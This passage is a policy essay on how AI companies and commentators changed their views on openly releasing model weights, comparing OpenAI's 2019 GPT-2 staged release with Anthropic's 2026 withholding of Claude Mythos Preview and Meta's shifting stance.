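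He wanted laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems early, and he accepted that delaying a release might sometimes make a model safer. Meta would also let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases. In 2023 Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told The Verge that individual companies should not make such decisions and that independent third parties should scrutinise them. Meta's arrangement only partly meets that standard, because the directors still sit on the company's own board.

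Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume open releases "now that" its new laboratory was running, which suggests that reorganisation had caused some of the pause. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggests other motives, including regaining momentum after weak models, reassuring investors and winning political support. These are a reporter's interpretations, but they explain the timing better than any new finding about safety does.

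### Critics and advocates

Connor Leahy planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 but decided against it in 2019. He had little commercial interest in the result, and he changed his mind because of an argument about good habits rather than a new case of misuse.

He gave up less by withholding his copy than it first seemed, because the copy was so weak, though he thought someone could use it to build a stronger model more quickly. His later work with EleutherAI suggests that he did not come to object in general to building such models outside large companies.

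Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted more gradually. In May 2026 they conceded that restricting access might help in the short run, but they did not present this as a reversal. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was withholding a model because of its hacking ability, which may have influenced them.

Nathan Lambert's doubts in October 2026 were more clearly a response to evidence. He largely kept his view but said publicly which reports had made him less sure of it.

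Other people did not change their minds. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and asking why anyone at Meta thought they could control something far more capable than themselves. Platformer made the related criticism that Zuckerberg had redefined safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control AI systems.

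Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models help people defend themselves against hacking. But he thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models, even fully open ones.

### GPT-2 after Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Many journalists compared it with GPT-2, and some misremembered the earlier episode. The Indian Express' *Mythos shock* attributes the words "too dangerous to release" to Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and now runs Anthropic. In its announcement, quoted in Shibuya's *GPT-2* (2022), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications" and called its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

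The difference in wording matters because later events can discredit a claim that a model is too dangerous, whereas running an experiment because the danger is uncertain can be reasonable even if nothing happens. The Indian Express judged the fears about GPT-2 "somewhat overblown", which is fair to the popular version of the warning but less fair to the original.

Anthropic also had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. According to The Decoder, Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The Indian Express reported that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges in a separate test by Britain's AISI.

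Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, attributes OpenAI's caution to ignorance and Anthropic's to knowledge. This is mostly right, because Anthropic came much closer than OpenAI to following Clark's advice that strong claims need strong evidence. But Anthropic's tests measured only what the model could do, not how many criminals would have used it or how much harm the restriction prevented.

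Anthropic's commercial interest makes this case harder to judge too. LiFO's *Είναι το Mythos της Anthropic τόσο έξυπνο και δυνατό που καταντά επικίνδυνο;*, a Greek commentary, notes that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and benefits if people believe it is exceptionally capable. Anthropic planned to charge its partners five times as much for Mythos as for its earlier Opus model once their free credits ran out. But a pure publicity stunt is less likely because Anthropic gave up immediate sales to everyone else, and because Google, a direct competitor, joined the project.

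Anthropic's partners could do more with the delay than the researchers who received GPT-2 could. Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws. Those repairs will still be in place when a similar model becomes public. OpenAI's partners could study propaganda and detection, but they had no comparable fix to distribute.

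The Mythos case therefore gives some support to withholding a model when defenders can use the time for specific work. It doesn't supply a reason that OpenAI lacked in 2019, and it doesn't directly concern open weights, because Anthropic was deciding who could use a closed service.

Some people had defended the GPT-2 delay as practice for a later, more dangerous model. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, said in 2019 that the staged release was not particularly useful in itself, because others could easily copy the work, but might set a precedent. For seven years the precedent had little visible effect, as companies mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them. Clark and Amodei brought their experience with GPT-2 to Anthropic, but there is no public account of whether it influenced the decision about Mythos.

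In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which Zuckerberg had called the most dangerous course. Axios relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, but "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces.

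### What prompted each change

| Change | Reason given | New evidence about harm | New model | Business position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy, 2019: against publishing his copy of GPT-2 | Developers should practise caution | None | His copy proved weak | No known stake |
| Sutskever, March 2023: against openness | Competition first, safety later | None cited | GPT-4 | More competitors and a costly model to protect |
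| Clark, June 2024: against some restrictions he might once have favoured | Five years of experience | Yes, though he gives few cases | Several generations after GPT-2 | Now at Anthropic; mixed interests |
| Altman, January 2025: towards openness | "Wrong side of history" | None cited | DeepSeek-R1 | A shrinking lead |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025: more caution | Safety, size and helping competitors | None; some evidence of self-improvement | Llama 4 | Behind competitors and spending far more |
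| Zuckerberg, August 2026: back towards openness | Balance of power | Defenders' use of open models | Muse | A new laboratory ready to publish |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, May 2026: restrictions may help briefly | More time for defenders | Not clear | Mythos, a month earlier | No known stake |
| Lambert, October 2026: less confident that open models are safe | More reported flaws and hacks | Yes, but not traced to an open model | GLM-5.3 | Not clear |

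The three executives changed position when their companies' circumstances changed, but the timing doesn't establish their motives, because a new model can alter both a company's prospects and an honest person's view of the danger. Dated internal papers could help to show which of these led to each change. If OpenAI's plan to publish weights was drafted before R1's release on 20 January 2025, R1 could at most have sped it up. If Meta's safety staff had recommended holding back a model before Llama 4 disappointed users, the safety explanation for Zuckerberg's caution would be much stronger.

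Executives could also say in advance what would change their minds. Zuckerberg came close when he promised to adjust if harmful biological examples emerged, but he did not say how many examples it would take, how serious they would have to be, or what Meta could do about weights it had already published.
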